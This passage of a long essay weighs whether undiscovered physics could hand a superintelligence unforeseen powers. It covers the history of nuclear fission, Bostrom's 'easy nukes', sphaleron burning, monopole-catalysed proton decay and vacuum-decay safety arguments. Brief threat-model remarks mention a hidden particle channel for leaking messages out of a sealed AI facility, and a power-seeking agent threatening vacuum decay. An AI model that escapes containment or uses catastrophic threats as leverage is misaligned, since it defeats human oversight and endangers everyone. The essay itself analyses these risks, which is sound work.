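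Carroll adds that it is hard to imagine technological uses for such discoveries. This is the weakest part of his reply, since the case for unforeseeable capabilities is based on the limits of human imagination. A better argument is that the particles interact weakly. To use one, a machine has to produce it and then make it act on something, and the small coupling reduces the effect at both steps.

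Neutrinos are the best example of what can be done in spite of this. Physicists have used them to monitor nuclear reactors from outside, since a running reactor emits them in huge numbers and no wall can block them. In 2012 a team at Fermilab used a neutrino beam to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of earth. An unknown particle with similar properties could carry messages out of a building that blocked every radio signal, which would matter to anyone trying to keep an AI system isolated. But the Fermilab team needed a large particle accelerator to send the message and a detector weighing many tonnes to receive it, and the link carried about one bit every ten seconds.

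## Nuclear energy, 1896 to 1945: a newly found force that became a weapon

In 1895 physicists knew of two forces, gravity and electromagnetism. Fifty years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with bombs that depended on a third, the strong nuclear force, which acts inside ordinary atoms. Nuclear reactions release millions of times more energy per atom than chemical reactions, and nobody in 1895 could have prepared for such a weapon. This is the best historical example in the case for unforeseeable capabilities. Whether people should expect something similar today depends on how much warning they had then, and on what gaps physicists could already see in their theories.

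### From uranium salts to the neutron

Early in 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel left uranium salts on a wrapped photographic plate in a dark drawer. When he developed the plate he found a strong image, so the uranium must have emitted rays without first absorbing light. Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had noticed uranium salts darkening his plates in the 1850s, but nobody investigated further.

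Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, working at McGill University in Montreal, found that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements. By 1903, according to *The Central Role of Energy*, a study of Soddy's ideas, they had established that atoms store more than a million times as much energy as any source previously known on Earth. But radium releases its energy over thousands of years, and neither heat nor chemical treatment could speed this up.

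Kragh's *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (2012) traces modern atomic and nuclear physics largely to experiments on radioactivity. Most of these experiments were cheap. Rutherford's apparatus was worth a few thousand dollars at most, according to Andrade's *Rutherford and the Nature of the Atom* (1964). In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who worked with Rutherford in Manchester, fired alpha particles (fast helium nuclei) at gold foil and found that a few bounced back. Two years later Rutherford explained that this happened because nearly all of an atom's mass sits in a tiny, positively charged nucleus.

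The positive charges in a nucleus repel each other, so a stronger attraction must hold them together. This attraction, the strong nuclear force, reaches only about 10⁻¹⁵ metres. The nuclei of neighbouring atoms are about a hundred thousand times further apart than that, which is why no earlier experiment had detected the force.

Electrical repulsion also keeps out most particles that physicists fire at a nucleus. In 1932 James Chadwick, at Cambridge, discovered the neutron, which is about as heavy as a proton but has no electric charge. Because nuclei don't repel it, even a slow neutron can drift into one.

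### Moonshine and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, argues in his defense that he was discussing a particular kind of experiment. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons, and each split released about 17 million eV. At half a million eV per proton, about one proton in 35 would have had to split a nucleus for the reactions to release as much energy as the beam carried. Far fewer than one in a million did, because nearly all the protons lost their energy to electrons in the target.

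Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts what happened next. On 12 September, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech. It annoyed him so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a nucleus hit by one neutron released two. Those two could cause two more reactions, which would release four neutrons, and so on. A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.5 × 10²⁴ atoms, and 81 doublings are enough to reach that number. If each doubling takes a hundredth of a microsecond, the process takes less than a microsecond.

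Szilard did not know of any element that would do this, and for years he favoured wrong ones, such as beryllium. But he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He described how a nuclear explosive would work five years before anyone knew of a reaction that could drive one.

Others had given vaguer warnings. H. G. Wells, who had read Soddy, wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, mentions the idea that atoms might hold enough energy to destroy the world, along with Rutherford's doubts that anyone could tame it. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper the Backreaction post quotes, argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible weapon as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared people might release the energy before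 they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, anyone who relied on the public statements of Rutherford, the leading expert, would have been misled about what he expected.

### Four years of misread experiments

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. A heavy nucleus usually absorbed the neutron and then turned one of its neutrons into a proton, which moved it one place up the periodic table. Uranium, with 92 protons, was the heaviest element known, so Fermi expected to make element 93. He found a mixture of radioactive substances with at least four different half-lives (the time in which half of a substance decays). He tentatively concluded that he had made elements 93 and 94, but he had been splitting uranium nuclei.

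Within months, the chemist Ida Noddack wrote that the nucleus might have broken into several large fragments, but she did no experiment to check. According to *A brief history of the "Delayed" discovery of nuclear fission*, nobody took her paper seriously, including Noddack herself. Physicists believed that a nucleus could not lose a piece heavier than an alpha particle.

Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls fission "totally unexpected", unlike the neutrino and the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted long before anyone detected them. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, replies that chemists were also to blame for the delay. They assumed that elements beyond uranium would behave like transition metals, so when some of the fragments did, the chemists took them for new elements. Pearson accepts the point but doubts that better chemistry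 would have been enough, since Fermi had also ignored the large number of half-lives, which should have been a warning.

Fermi's group also missed fission partly through bad luck. They had looked for unusual alpha particles from uranium, and had covered it with aluminium foil to block the alpha particles it emits naturally. The foil also stopped the fission fragments. Frisch and Wheeler (1967) point out in *The discovery of fission* that these fragments produce more than ten times as much ionisation as anything physicists had seen before, so without the foil they would have been hard to miss.

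In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons contained barium, which has only 56 protons. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist and long-time colleague who had fled Germany that summer. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation over Christmas, picturing the nucleus as a drop of liquid. The strong force acts like surface tension, holding the drop together, while the repulsion between protons pushes it apart. In uranium the two almost balance, so absorbing a neutron can make the drop wobble until it pinches in two. Once the halves are too far apart for the strong force to pull them back, their electric charges drive them apart with about 200 million eV of energy.

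Most of the energy released in fission is electrical, and the strong force holds it in until the nucleus splits. Physicists could release that energy without an equation for the strong force, which they did not find until the 1970s, because they knew from measurements that neutrons could split the nucleus.

### One fission and one kilogram

One fission releases about 50 million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom, which releases about 4 eV. The ratio for equal masses is smaller because a uranium atom weighs about twenty times as much as a carbon atom. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that slow neutrons split readily, releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules if every nucleus splits. That is about 2.5 million times as much as burning a kilogram of carbon and 20 million times as much as detonating a kilogram of TNT.

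Early in 1939 several groups found that each fission releases two or three neutrons, as Szilard's chain reaction required. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, carried out the first nuclear test, in New Mexico. The fission of little more than a kilogram of metal produced an explosion equivalent to more than 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

Some well-informed people found this hard to believe even at the end. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Admiral William Leahy, then the most senior American military officer: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. Nielsen points out that he had reason to be sceptical, because two pieces of metal that a person could carry do not look as if they could destroy a city when brought together. Leahy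 was in much the same position as the tenth-century observer with the blueprint, except that some of his contemporaries could have explained the bomb to him.

### Whether physicists thought they were finished

Nuclear energy is the best example for an objection that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised on the blog Computational Complexity, that leading minds could nearly always have claimed to know the physics of everyday life. Albert Michelson, who was famous for his measurements of light and later won a Nobel Prize, came close to claiming it in July 1894. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, an address in Chicago, he thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established". Becquerel discovered radioactivity less than two years later.

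Michelson began the sentence by admitting that it is never safe to say the future holds no marvels. He was bolder in a 1903 book, published the year Rutherford and Soddy made their estimate of atomic energy. He wrote that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered, and that the chance of anyone replacing them was "exceedingly remote". But he also expected that pushing measurements to extremes would reveal new laws. One of his examples was Lord Rayleigh's discovery of argon, which began with a tiny discrepancy in the weight of nitrogen.

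Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the age, is often credited with the most famous remark of this kind, that there was nothing new to discover in physics, but he probably never said it. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, treats the remark, usually dated to 1900, as a misquotation, and Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, finds that Kelvin said something quite different in his lecture of April 1900. Kelvin described two serious problems, which he called clouds, and solving them eventually took special relativity and quantum mechanics. James Clerk Maxwell is also said to have believed that physics was coming to an end, but when he described that opinion in 1871 he was arguing against it.

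Some people did think physics was nearly complete. Max Planck, whose work in 1900 began quantum theory, recalled that his teacher Philipp von Jolly had described it that way in the 1870s. In *Nineteenth and Twentieth Century Clouds Over the Twenty-First Century Virtual Observatory*, the cosmologist Peebles cites the historian Lawrence Badash, who called this sense of completeness a "low-grade infection". Peebles thinks it had little effect on the research of leading physicists.

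He also notes that people still use and teach the electromagnetism and thermodynamics of 1900. Michelson correctly expected these laws to last, but he was wrong that little of importance was missing. This is the more worrying kind of mistake for Sean Carroll, because he also claims that nothing important is missing, though only within the everyday regime.

### What the 1890s could not explain

In Carroll's defence, physicists at the end of the nineteenth century could not explain several ordinary things, including how the Sun kept shining. If it were burning like coal, it would last only a few thousand years. Kelvin and Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that it shone by slowly shrinking, which would keep it going for about 30 million years. Geologists and biologists thought the Earth was much older than that, and Charles Darwin had once estimated that a single English valley took 300 million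 years to erode. Kelvin concluded that the geologists were wrong. The missing energy source was nuclear fusion, and in 1938 Hans Bethe worked out how it powers the Sun.

Another puzzle, Kelvin's second cloud, was how much heat it takes to warm a gas in a bottle. The physics of the time implied that heat is shared equally among all the ways a molecule can move. A molecule of two atoms has seven shares: three for travelling, two for rotating and two for vibrating. But as Montambaux explains, the measured heat capacity of such gases corresponded to only five. The vibration seemed to be missing, and the discrepancy grew for larger molecules, which have more ways to vibrate. Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1907 by proposing that vibrations can take up energy only in whole steps. For nitrogen one step is about 0.3 eV, more than ten times the energy of thermal motion at room temperature,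 so collisions rarely supply enough to start a vibration.

Mercury vapour was even stranger. It emits light in many sharply defined colours, called spectral lines, so its atoms had to contain moving parts. But when heated, it behaved as if its atoms had no parts and could not even rotate. Peebles describes Kelvin's struggle to imagine such an atom.

Physicists in 1894 could have noticed that these puzzles, apart from the one about the Sun, all concerned ordinary matter at ordinary energies, and that anyone with a good laboratory could reproduce them. Carroll thinks no puzzle of this kind is left today.

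But physicists can also fail to notice that something needs explaining. Carroll has said that a century ago physics could not account for why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena*, a blog post replying to him, objects that in 1880 neither looked like evidence against the known laws, although its author thinks Carroll is probably right. The objection is weak for the Sun, because Kelvin's quarrel with the geologists was already well under way. It is much stronger for tables, because, as the science blogging site Science 2.0 points out, nineteenth-century physicists took the stability of matter for granted. The problem became apparent only after Rutherford found the nucleus, since by the known laws the electrons around it should radiate away their energy and fall in within about a hundred-billionth of a second.

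The same post suggests a modern equivalent. People accept that time runs in one direction and that eggs break but do not reassemble, yet the explanation seems to depend on conditions at the Big Bang, which nobody understands. This could well be a real gap in physics, but it is hard to see what filling it would let anyone build. Engineers already know how heat and disorder behave, and a theory of the early universe would have to agree with what they know.

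### Whether today's open problems are similar

Physicists now face several well-known puzzles, including dark matter, dark energy and the masses of neutrinos. In 2002, Peebles compared the first two with Kelvin's clouds, because each is a clear failure in an otherwise successful theory. The comparison is a good guide to the future of astronomy, but it is much weaker evidence for unforeseen capabilities because the new puzzles barely involve ordinary matter.

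Astronomers have detected dark matter only through its gravity. If it is spread evenly through this part of the galaxy, the Earth contains less than a kilogram of it at any moment. Dark energy is even more dilute. An Earth-sized volume contains about as much of it as the energy released by burning 14 tonnes of oil, and nobody knows how to extract it. Neutrinos do come from ordinary matter, and the original Standard Model gave them no mass, so their masses probably point to unknown particles or interactions. But each neutrino has less than about a millionth of an electron's mass, and physicists needed huge detectors to show that it has any.

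The closest parallel to the 1890s is the problem of vacuum energy, which Peebles calls the darkest part of the cloud. Quantum theory assigns some energy to empty space. In 1916 Walther Nernst added up the contributions from light at laboratory wavelengths and got the equivalent of about a gram per cubic centimetre. The gravity of that much energy would make the universe look nothing like the one astronomers observe. Wolfgang Pauli advised ignoring the vacuum energy. Rayleigh had met a similar problem in 1900, when he applied the equal sharing of heat to radiation and found that the total energy at high frequencies was infinite. Physicists solved that problem with quantum theory, which led to transistors and lasers. It would be rash to rule out something comparable from the vacuum energy.

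The two cases differ in what people could measure. The radiation law failed for light from a hot oven, which experimenters in Berlin could study freely. Excess vacuum energy would affect only gravity, and its absence leaves experimenters with nothing to manipulate. Effective field theory is another reason for confidence, because physicists can use it to estimate how strongly unknown physics could affect ordinary matter.

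The record of past mistakes is a reason to doubt claims that physics is complete, but it is poor evidence that another force like the nuclear one remains undiscovered. Before 1896 physicists had never explored the inside of the atom, where that force acts. Since then they have explored it down to distances far smaller than a proton.

### Easy nukes

In a thought experiment called "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the thought experiment, Szilard discovers that anyone can release nuclear energy by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

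In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard tries to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Banning nuclear physics would make people curious why it was banned, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, using constant surveillance and harsh punishments. Even so, extortionists or people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

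A physicist in 1930 could have put a limit on the energy of a nuclear weapon, but could not have shown that easy nukes were impossible. Einstein's formula E = mc² implies that a kilogram of anything can release at most 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and fission releases less than a thousandth of that. This limits the damage, not how easily someone could cause it. Neutrons, which nobody had discovered, can enter a nucleus without being pushed. Without knowing this, a physicist might have plausibly argued that a battery could not set off a nuclear explosion, because it gives each electron only an electronvolt or two, while pushing a charged particle into a nucleus takes hundreds of thousands. Today physicists know which nuclei neutrons can split and how many new neutrons come out, so they can rule out Bostrom's device.

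Part of the luck was timing. Natural uranium today is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so the Manhattan Project had to build enormous factories to concentrate it. Uranium-235 decays faster than the common form, so the proportion used to be higher. Two billion years ago it was between 3 and 4 per cent, enough for natural chain reactions to run underground at Oklo in Gabon, though they did not explode. When the Earth formed, it was nearly a quarter. A civilisation that arose much earlier in its planet's history would have found nuclear weapons much easier to make under the same laws of physics.

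Nielsen makes the same general point with an invented planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in it, so one hot enough spark could set the whole desert alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they understood a good deal of chemistry. Nielsen also argues that something this easy to set off need not have happened already by accident, because accidents produce arrangements of matter at random, and there are far too many possible arrangements for billions of years to cover. Someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

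The inhabitants of his planet lack only some chemistry, but the physicists of 1930 had not yet discovered the neutron, a basic particle. A modern version of easy nukes based on a new fundamental law would require another particle that enters nuclei as readily as the neutron and has gone undetected in a century of experiments on nuclei.

### Thinking time and laboratory time

The nuclear story lasted 49 years, and a faster mind could have shortened some parts of it much more than others.

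| Step | People | Equipment | What caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity, 1896 | Becquerel | Uranium salts and photographic plates | Nobody followed up a similar observation from the 1850s |
| Nucleus, 1911 | Rutherford, Geiger and Marsden | Radioactive source, gold foil and a glowing screen | About two years to interpret the result |
| Neutron, 1932 | Chadwick, building on work in Berlin and Paris | Polonium, beryllium and a particle detector | Twelve years from Rutherford's guess that it existed |
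| Chain reaction, 1933 | Szilard | None | Discovery of the neutron |
| Fission, 1938 | Hahn, Strassmann, Meitner and Frisch | Neutron source, chemicals and home-made counters | Four years of misread results |
| First test, 1945 | More than 100,000 | Factories and reactors | Production of uranium-235 and plutonium |

The best opportunity to foresee fission was between 1934 and 1938. Measurements of atomic masses already implied that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. Fermi had results that did not fit his explanation, and Noddack had published the correct one. A better reasoner with the same papers could have put these together and proposed the decisive experiment, which was to look for the fragments of a split nucleus. The experiment was simple, and took Frisch a few days in January 1939.

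Before 1932, thought alone would have achieved much less. Rutherford correctly guessed in 1920 that a neutral particle existed, but nobody could use it until experimenters learned how to produce it. Szilard could not have calculated how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, so he had to measure it. If the average had been below one, there would have been no chain reaction and no bomb.

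After 1939 the main delay was in industrial production. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than 20 billion dollars in 2023 money. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4 per cent of the spending, and most of the rest went on producing uranium and plutonium. A superintelligence might have found a cheaper method of production, but it would still have needed large amounts of ore, power and machinery, which are difficult to hide.

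Saving a few years of thought could still have mattered a great deal. Pearson believes the Second World War would almost certainly have taken a different form if scientists had discovered fission even two years earlier. It might have become a nuclear war sooner, or fear of the new weapons might have prevented the war and let the Nazi regime survive.

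## Physics above everyday energies: destroying protons and destabilising the vacuum

Sean Carroll trusts the known laws up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle but makes no claim about higher energies. Physics beyond those laws almost certainly exists. Drewes (2014), in *How Many New Particles Do We Need After the Higgs Boson?*, lists four observations that the Standard Model and general relativity cannot explain: the geometry of the observable universe, neutrinos changing from one kind to another, the nature of dark matter, and the fact that the universe contains matter but almost no antimatter. Some of the explanations may lie near 10²⁵ eV, where many physicists expect the known forces to merge into one. If so, Drewes thinks people would most likely never be able to study them in experiments.

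An agent that wants power would gain from high-energy collisions only if they released energy already stored in matter or in empty space, or started a reaction that spreads. Most collisions return only the energy that the machine put in, as a spray of particles that soon decay.

### The sphaleron barrier

Matter stores far more energy than nuclear reactions release. A proton's mass is equivalent to 938 million eV, while splitting uranium releases less than a million eV for each proton and neutron in the nucleus. An agent that could turn protons into much lighter particles could get about a thousand times more energy per kilogram than uranium fission provides, and could use water or sand as fuel.

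The Standard Model already predicts a way to destroy protons. The fields that carry the weak force have many states of lowest energy, which differ in how many times the fields wind around themselves. An energy barrier separates each state from the next, and physicists call the unstable arrangement at the top of the barrier a sphaleron. Gerard 't Hooft showed in 1976 that the number of quarks changes when the fields pass from one state to the next. Nine quarks, enough for three protons or neutrons, can become three antileptons, the antiparticles of electrons, neutrinos and similar particles.

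In cold matter the fields can cross the barrier only by quantum tunnelling, which is so rare that a proton would last about 10¹⁴¹ years, according to *Electroweak stars* (Dai, Lue and colleagues, 2009). *Baryon number violating rate as a function of the proton-proton collision energy* (Qiu and Tye, 2023) puts the barrier's height at 9 trillion eV (9 TeV). One crossing destroys three protons or neutrons, whose combined mass is equivalent to 2.8 billion eV, so going over the barrier takes about 3,000 times the energy it yields.

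That comparison is slightly unfair, because the 9 TeV comes out again as fast particles and finally as heat. But to produce net energy, a machine would have to put more than 99.97 per cent of that energy back into new collisions, and the best gas-fired power stations turn only a little over 60 per cent of their heat into electricity.

One crossing also cannot start a chain reaction, as nuclear fission can. When two quarks cross the barrier, they turn into about ten particles, which share the 9 TeV. If one of these hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into the forward motion of the debris. Only about 0.04 TeV is left to make anything new, which is about 200 times less than another crossing needs.

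Nobody has yet observed a crossing. The LHC collides protons with a total energy of 13.6 TeV, but a sphaleron is hundreds of times smaller than a proton. *Bloch Wave Function for the Periodic Sphaleron Potential* (2015) points out that only the energy of the individual quarks therefore counts, which is only part of that total.

Physicists also disagree about how often quarks with enough energy would cross the barrier. Many expect crossings to be extremely rare, because two particles would have to turn into a smooth, coordinated lump of fields. The 2015 paper argues that this suppression vanishes above the barrier. *Search for Sphalerons in Proton-Proton Collisions* (2016) compared that idea with LHC data and ruled out the most optimistic estimate of the rate. Qiu and Tye calculate that, if the idea is right, raising the collision energy from 13 to 25 TeV would make crossings about ten thousand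 times more frequent, but raising it from 50 to 100 TeV would make them only about ten times more frequent.

### Burning quarks with heat

Another way over the barrier is to heat matter. Above about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ degrees, crossings are routine, as they were in the first hundred-billionth of a second after the Big Bang. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark imagines a "sphaelerizer" that would compress ordinary matter until it reached a couple of quadrillion degrees, wait for sphalerons to turn most of the quarks into lighter particles, and then let the hot mixture expand and do work. He compares it to a diesel engine, but says it would be a billion times more efficient.

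A diesel engine gets more energy from burning its fuel than it uses to compress it, but the sphaelerizer would use far more energy in compression than it released. At the temperatures and densities that Dai and colleagues consider, each quark carries about 10¹¹ eV, so the three quarks of a proton carry 3 × 10¹¹ eV. Converting the proton's mass would release less than 10⁹ eV. The engine would therefore have to recover more than 99.7 per cent of the work of compression to break even. It would also have to hold matter at a pressure of roughly 10⁴⁵ pascals, whereas the strongest known materials fail below 10¹².

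Tegmark's evidence is that the process already took place in the early universe, and that less than a billionth of the matter there survived, but sphalerons did not cause that loss. As Drewes explains, the early universe contained almost equal amounts of matter and antimatter, which annihilated each other and left the tiny excess that is today's matter. A tank of water contains no antimatter to annihilate its matter. Sphalerons could still destroy most of its protons and neutrons, but the antileptons they produced would build up and eventually stop the reaction. Only pure hydrogen would have enough electrons to cancel them.

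Gravity could provide the compression. Dai and colleagues calculated the structure of an "electroweak star" with 1.3 times the mass of the Sun and a radius of about 8 kilometres. Its core, a few centimetres across, would contain more mass than the Earth and be hot enough to burn quarks. As the core burned, gravity would pull in more fuel, and neutrinos would carry off energy and surplus antileptons. They estimated that the star could last more than ten million years. They left the question of its stability to later work, and nobody has observed such a star. Self-sustaining sphaleron burning, if possible at all, probably requires something as heavy as a star.

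### Magnetic monopoles as a catalyst

Carroll argues that undiscovered heavy particles must be too rare to affect ordinary matter. A catalyst would be an exception, because a single particle could cause the same reaction repeatedly. The best-studied candidate is the magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole. Every known magnet has both a north and a south pole.

Paul Dirac showed in 1931 that magnetic monopoles, if they existed, would explain why electric charge comes in whole multiples of a basic unit. In 1974 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov independently found that monopoles are predicted by grand unified theories, in which the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces become one force at high energies. Mitsou (2026), in *Magnetic monopoles*, gives their mass as around 10²⁴ eV or more. A mass of 10²⁴ eV is about two nanograms, roughly that of two thousand bacteria.

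Grand unified theories also contain very heavy particles that can turn quarks into leptons. In an ordinary proton these act so rarely that nobody has ever seen a proton decay. At the centre of a monopole, the forces are still unified and quarks are not firmly distinct from leptons. The monopole's magnetic field lets some of the quarks in a passing proton reach this centre. A quark that goes in can come out as a positron, and the remains of the proton fly off as a pion. The monopole does not change, so it can destroy the next proton in the same way. Curtis Callan and Valery Rubakov worked out this mechanism in the early 1980s. *Proton stability in grand unified theories, in strings, and in branes* notes that, unlike ordinary proton decay, this process does not become slower when the unified particles are heavier.

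The power a monopole gives off depends on how often it meets protons. Mitsou puts the likelihood of the reaction in the same range as for reactions of the strong nuclear force, and higher for slow monopoles. By that rule, a monopole in water would destroy about 20 million protons and neutrons a second and give off about three milliwatts. *Search for GUT Monopoles at Super-Kamiokande* (2012), from the team that runs an underground detector in Japan, uses a rule in which the likelihood increases more at low speeds, which would give something like 15 watts. At either power, a monopole would be a dangerous source of radiation, but ordinary instruments could detect it.

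To run a power station or destroy a city, an agent would need enormous numbers of monopoles, but there are strict limits on how many exist nearby. The galaxy's magnetic field would accelerate monopoles and lose energy to them, so the field could not have survived if there were many. MACRO, a detector that ran under an Italian mountain in the 1990s, set a stricter limit of about one monopole a year through an area the size of a football pitch.

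The limit is far stricter for monopoles that destroy protons. The Sun would trap them, and the protons they destroyed there would produce neutrinos, which Super-Kamiokande has looked for and not found. If monopoles move at a thousandth of the speed of light, no more than about 3,000 of them can hit the whole Earth each year. An agent that caught every one for a year would have a power source of between ten watts and fifty kilowatts, at most about the output of a small car's engine. A faster reaction would not increase this power, because it would also produce more neutrinos in the Sun and tighten the limit in proportion.

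The Super-Kamiokande limit does not apply above about 10²⁶ eV, because many monopoles that heavy would pass through the Sun. Neutron stars are better at stopping them. If such monopoles were common, they would destroy protons and neutrons inside old neutron stars, making the stars brighter than astronomers observe. Catalysis might not happen at all. *A new solar neutrino channel for grand-unification monopole searches* (2018) points out that some unified theories have monopoles that do not destroy protons, and others have no monopoles.

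Making monopoles would be even harder than catching them. No foreseeable accelerator comes close to the energy needed, and a monopole of this kind is a large, organised object that two colliding particles would hardly ever form. Mitsou gives a suppression factor of about 10⁻²³⁸. Very strong magnetic fields might create monopoles without this suppression, but nobody knows how to produce fields strong enough for monopoles this heavy.

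### Vacuum decay and the cosmic-ray argument

Empty space might also hold energy that could be released. The vacuum may be in a low-energy state that isn't the lowest, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. A bubble of the lower state would release energy in proportion to its volume, but forming its wall would take energy in proportion to its surface area. A small bubble would therefore collapse, but one above a critical size would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No agent could use this as a source of power, because the bubble would destroy the agent too. The danger is that someone might trigger a bubble by accident, or that an agent that doesn't care about surviving might threaten to.

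Physicists examined such dangers before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in 2000. People worried that it might trigger vacuum decay, create tiny black holes that might swallow the Earth, or produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of quark matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, co-written by Frank Wilczek, concluded that established physical laws firmly exclude all three.

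One argument about the risk of vacuum decay does not depend on knowing the relevant laws of physics. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) traces it to a 1983 paper by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting matter for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, it should have happened already.

The comparison requires a correction, because a cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, and much of its energy then goes into moving the debris forward. For a particle of energy E striking a much slower proton of mass m, the energy available for new processes is

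E_collision = √(2 E mc²)

The most energetic cosmic rays on record carry about 3 × 10²⁰ eV. When one hits a stationary proton, whose mass is 9.38 × 10⁸ eV, the available energy is 7.5 × 10¹⁴ eV, or 750 TeV, which is 55 times the energy of a collision at the LHC. A cosmic ray of only 10¹⁷ eV matches the LHC, and more than 10²¹ of those have hit the Earth since it formed. Two cosmic rays can also collide head-on in space, where the available energy could reach hundreds of millions of TeV. These collisions are very rare, but a single one anywhere in the visible universe could be enough to trigger vacuum decay.

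### What the argument leaves out

Cosmic rays do not fully reproduce what happens in a collider, because the products of a cosmic-ray collision fly on at great speed and may pass through the Earth without harm. A collider brings particles together head-on, so it could leave a black hole or a strangelet moving slowly enough to stay. *Probing the Improbable* describes one answer to this problem, based on cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets they produced would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic field and end up inside new stars.

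*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* concludes that experiments at RHIC are safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but also that someone can always invent a special property of strangelets that defeats the argument. For example, strangelets might stop converting a star's matter once the strange core reached the mass of the Earth, so nobody could easily tell which stars contained such a core. According to the paper, such exceptions are extremely contrived.

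The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its rock directly. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* uses the most conservative estimate of how many dangerous strangelets these collisions would have produced. If RHIC were almost certain to produce one, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 on the Moon, which could hardly have survived. But if the chance at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, finds further possible flaws in these empirical arguments, though he says they do not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

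There is a deeper problem with treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Nobody could observe the Earth after it was destroyed, so people would find it intact however dangerous the universe was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, try to correct for this by using when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If something sterilised each region of space at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that a region lasted until time t would be e^(−t/τ). The more often this happened, the more likely observers would be to live on planets that formed early. Comparing the Earth's date with estimates of when habitable planets formed, they conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

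Tegmark and Bostrom then use the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, which puts the risk from accelerators at no more than 10⁻¹² a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the method contains a fundamental error and that the review supports only a factor of ten. The method seems to suit vacuum decay better than most other disasters. A danger that destroys planets one at a time threatens a planet only once it has formed, so it gives no advantage to planets that formed early. For those dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom also point out that the other planets in the Solar System still exist.

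For a superintelligence, the most important gap is that cosmic rays collide at random, usually two at a time, whereas a machine could focus huge numbers of particles on one spot in a chosen pattern. Vacuum decay requires a smooth bubble above a critical size, which two particles are very unlikely to form, for much the same reason that they rarely form a sphaleron. A deliberate arrangement of many particles might be much more likely to form one. Michael Nielsen's point about the planet with magnesium sand applies here too, since billions of years of accidents test only a tiny fraction of possible arrangements. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology.

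### How large the machine would have to be

The LHC uses magnets to keep its protons on a circular path. At a fixed magnetic field, the ring's radius must grow in proportion to the energy. A ring with the LHC's magnets would need a radius of about 400 light-years to reach the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV, at which gravity between individual particles becomes as important as the other forces.

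Even this is too optimistic, because protons on a curved path radiate energy. With the same magnets, the loss per lap grows as the cube of the energy. A proton at the LHC loses only a few thousand eV per lap, but above roughly 10¹⁷ eV it would lose all its energy in less than one lap. A ring that reached the Planck energy with tolerable losses would have to curve so gently that it would be larger than the observable universe.

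A straight accelerator avoids this loss, and its length depends on how much energy it can add per metre. In plasma accelerators, a pulse of light or particles drives a wave through ionised gas, and electrons gain energy by riding the wave. Over short distances, these machines reach about 10¹¹ volts per metre, roughly a thousand times more than conventional ones. The table compares a ring that uses the LHC's magnets and ignores radiation with a straight machine that keeps up this rate over its whole length, which nobody has managed.

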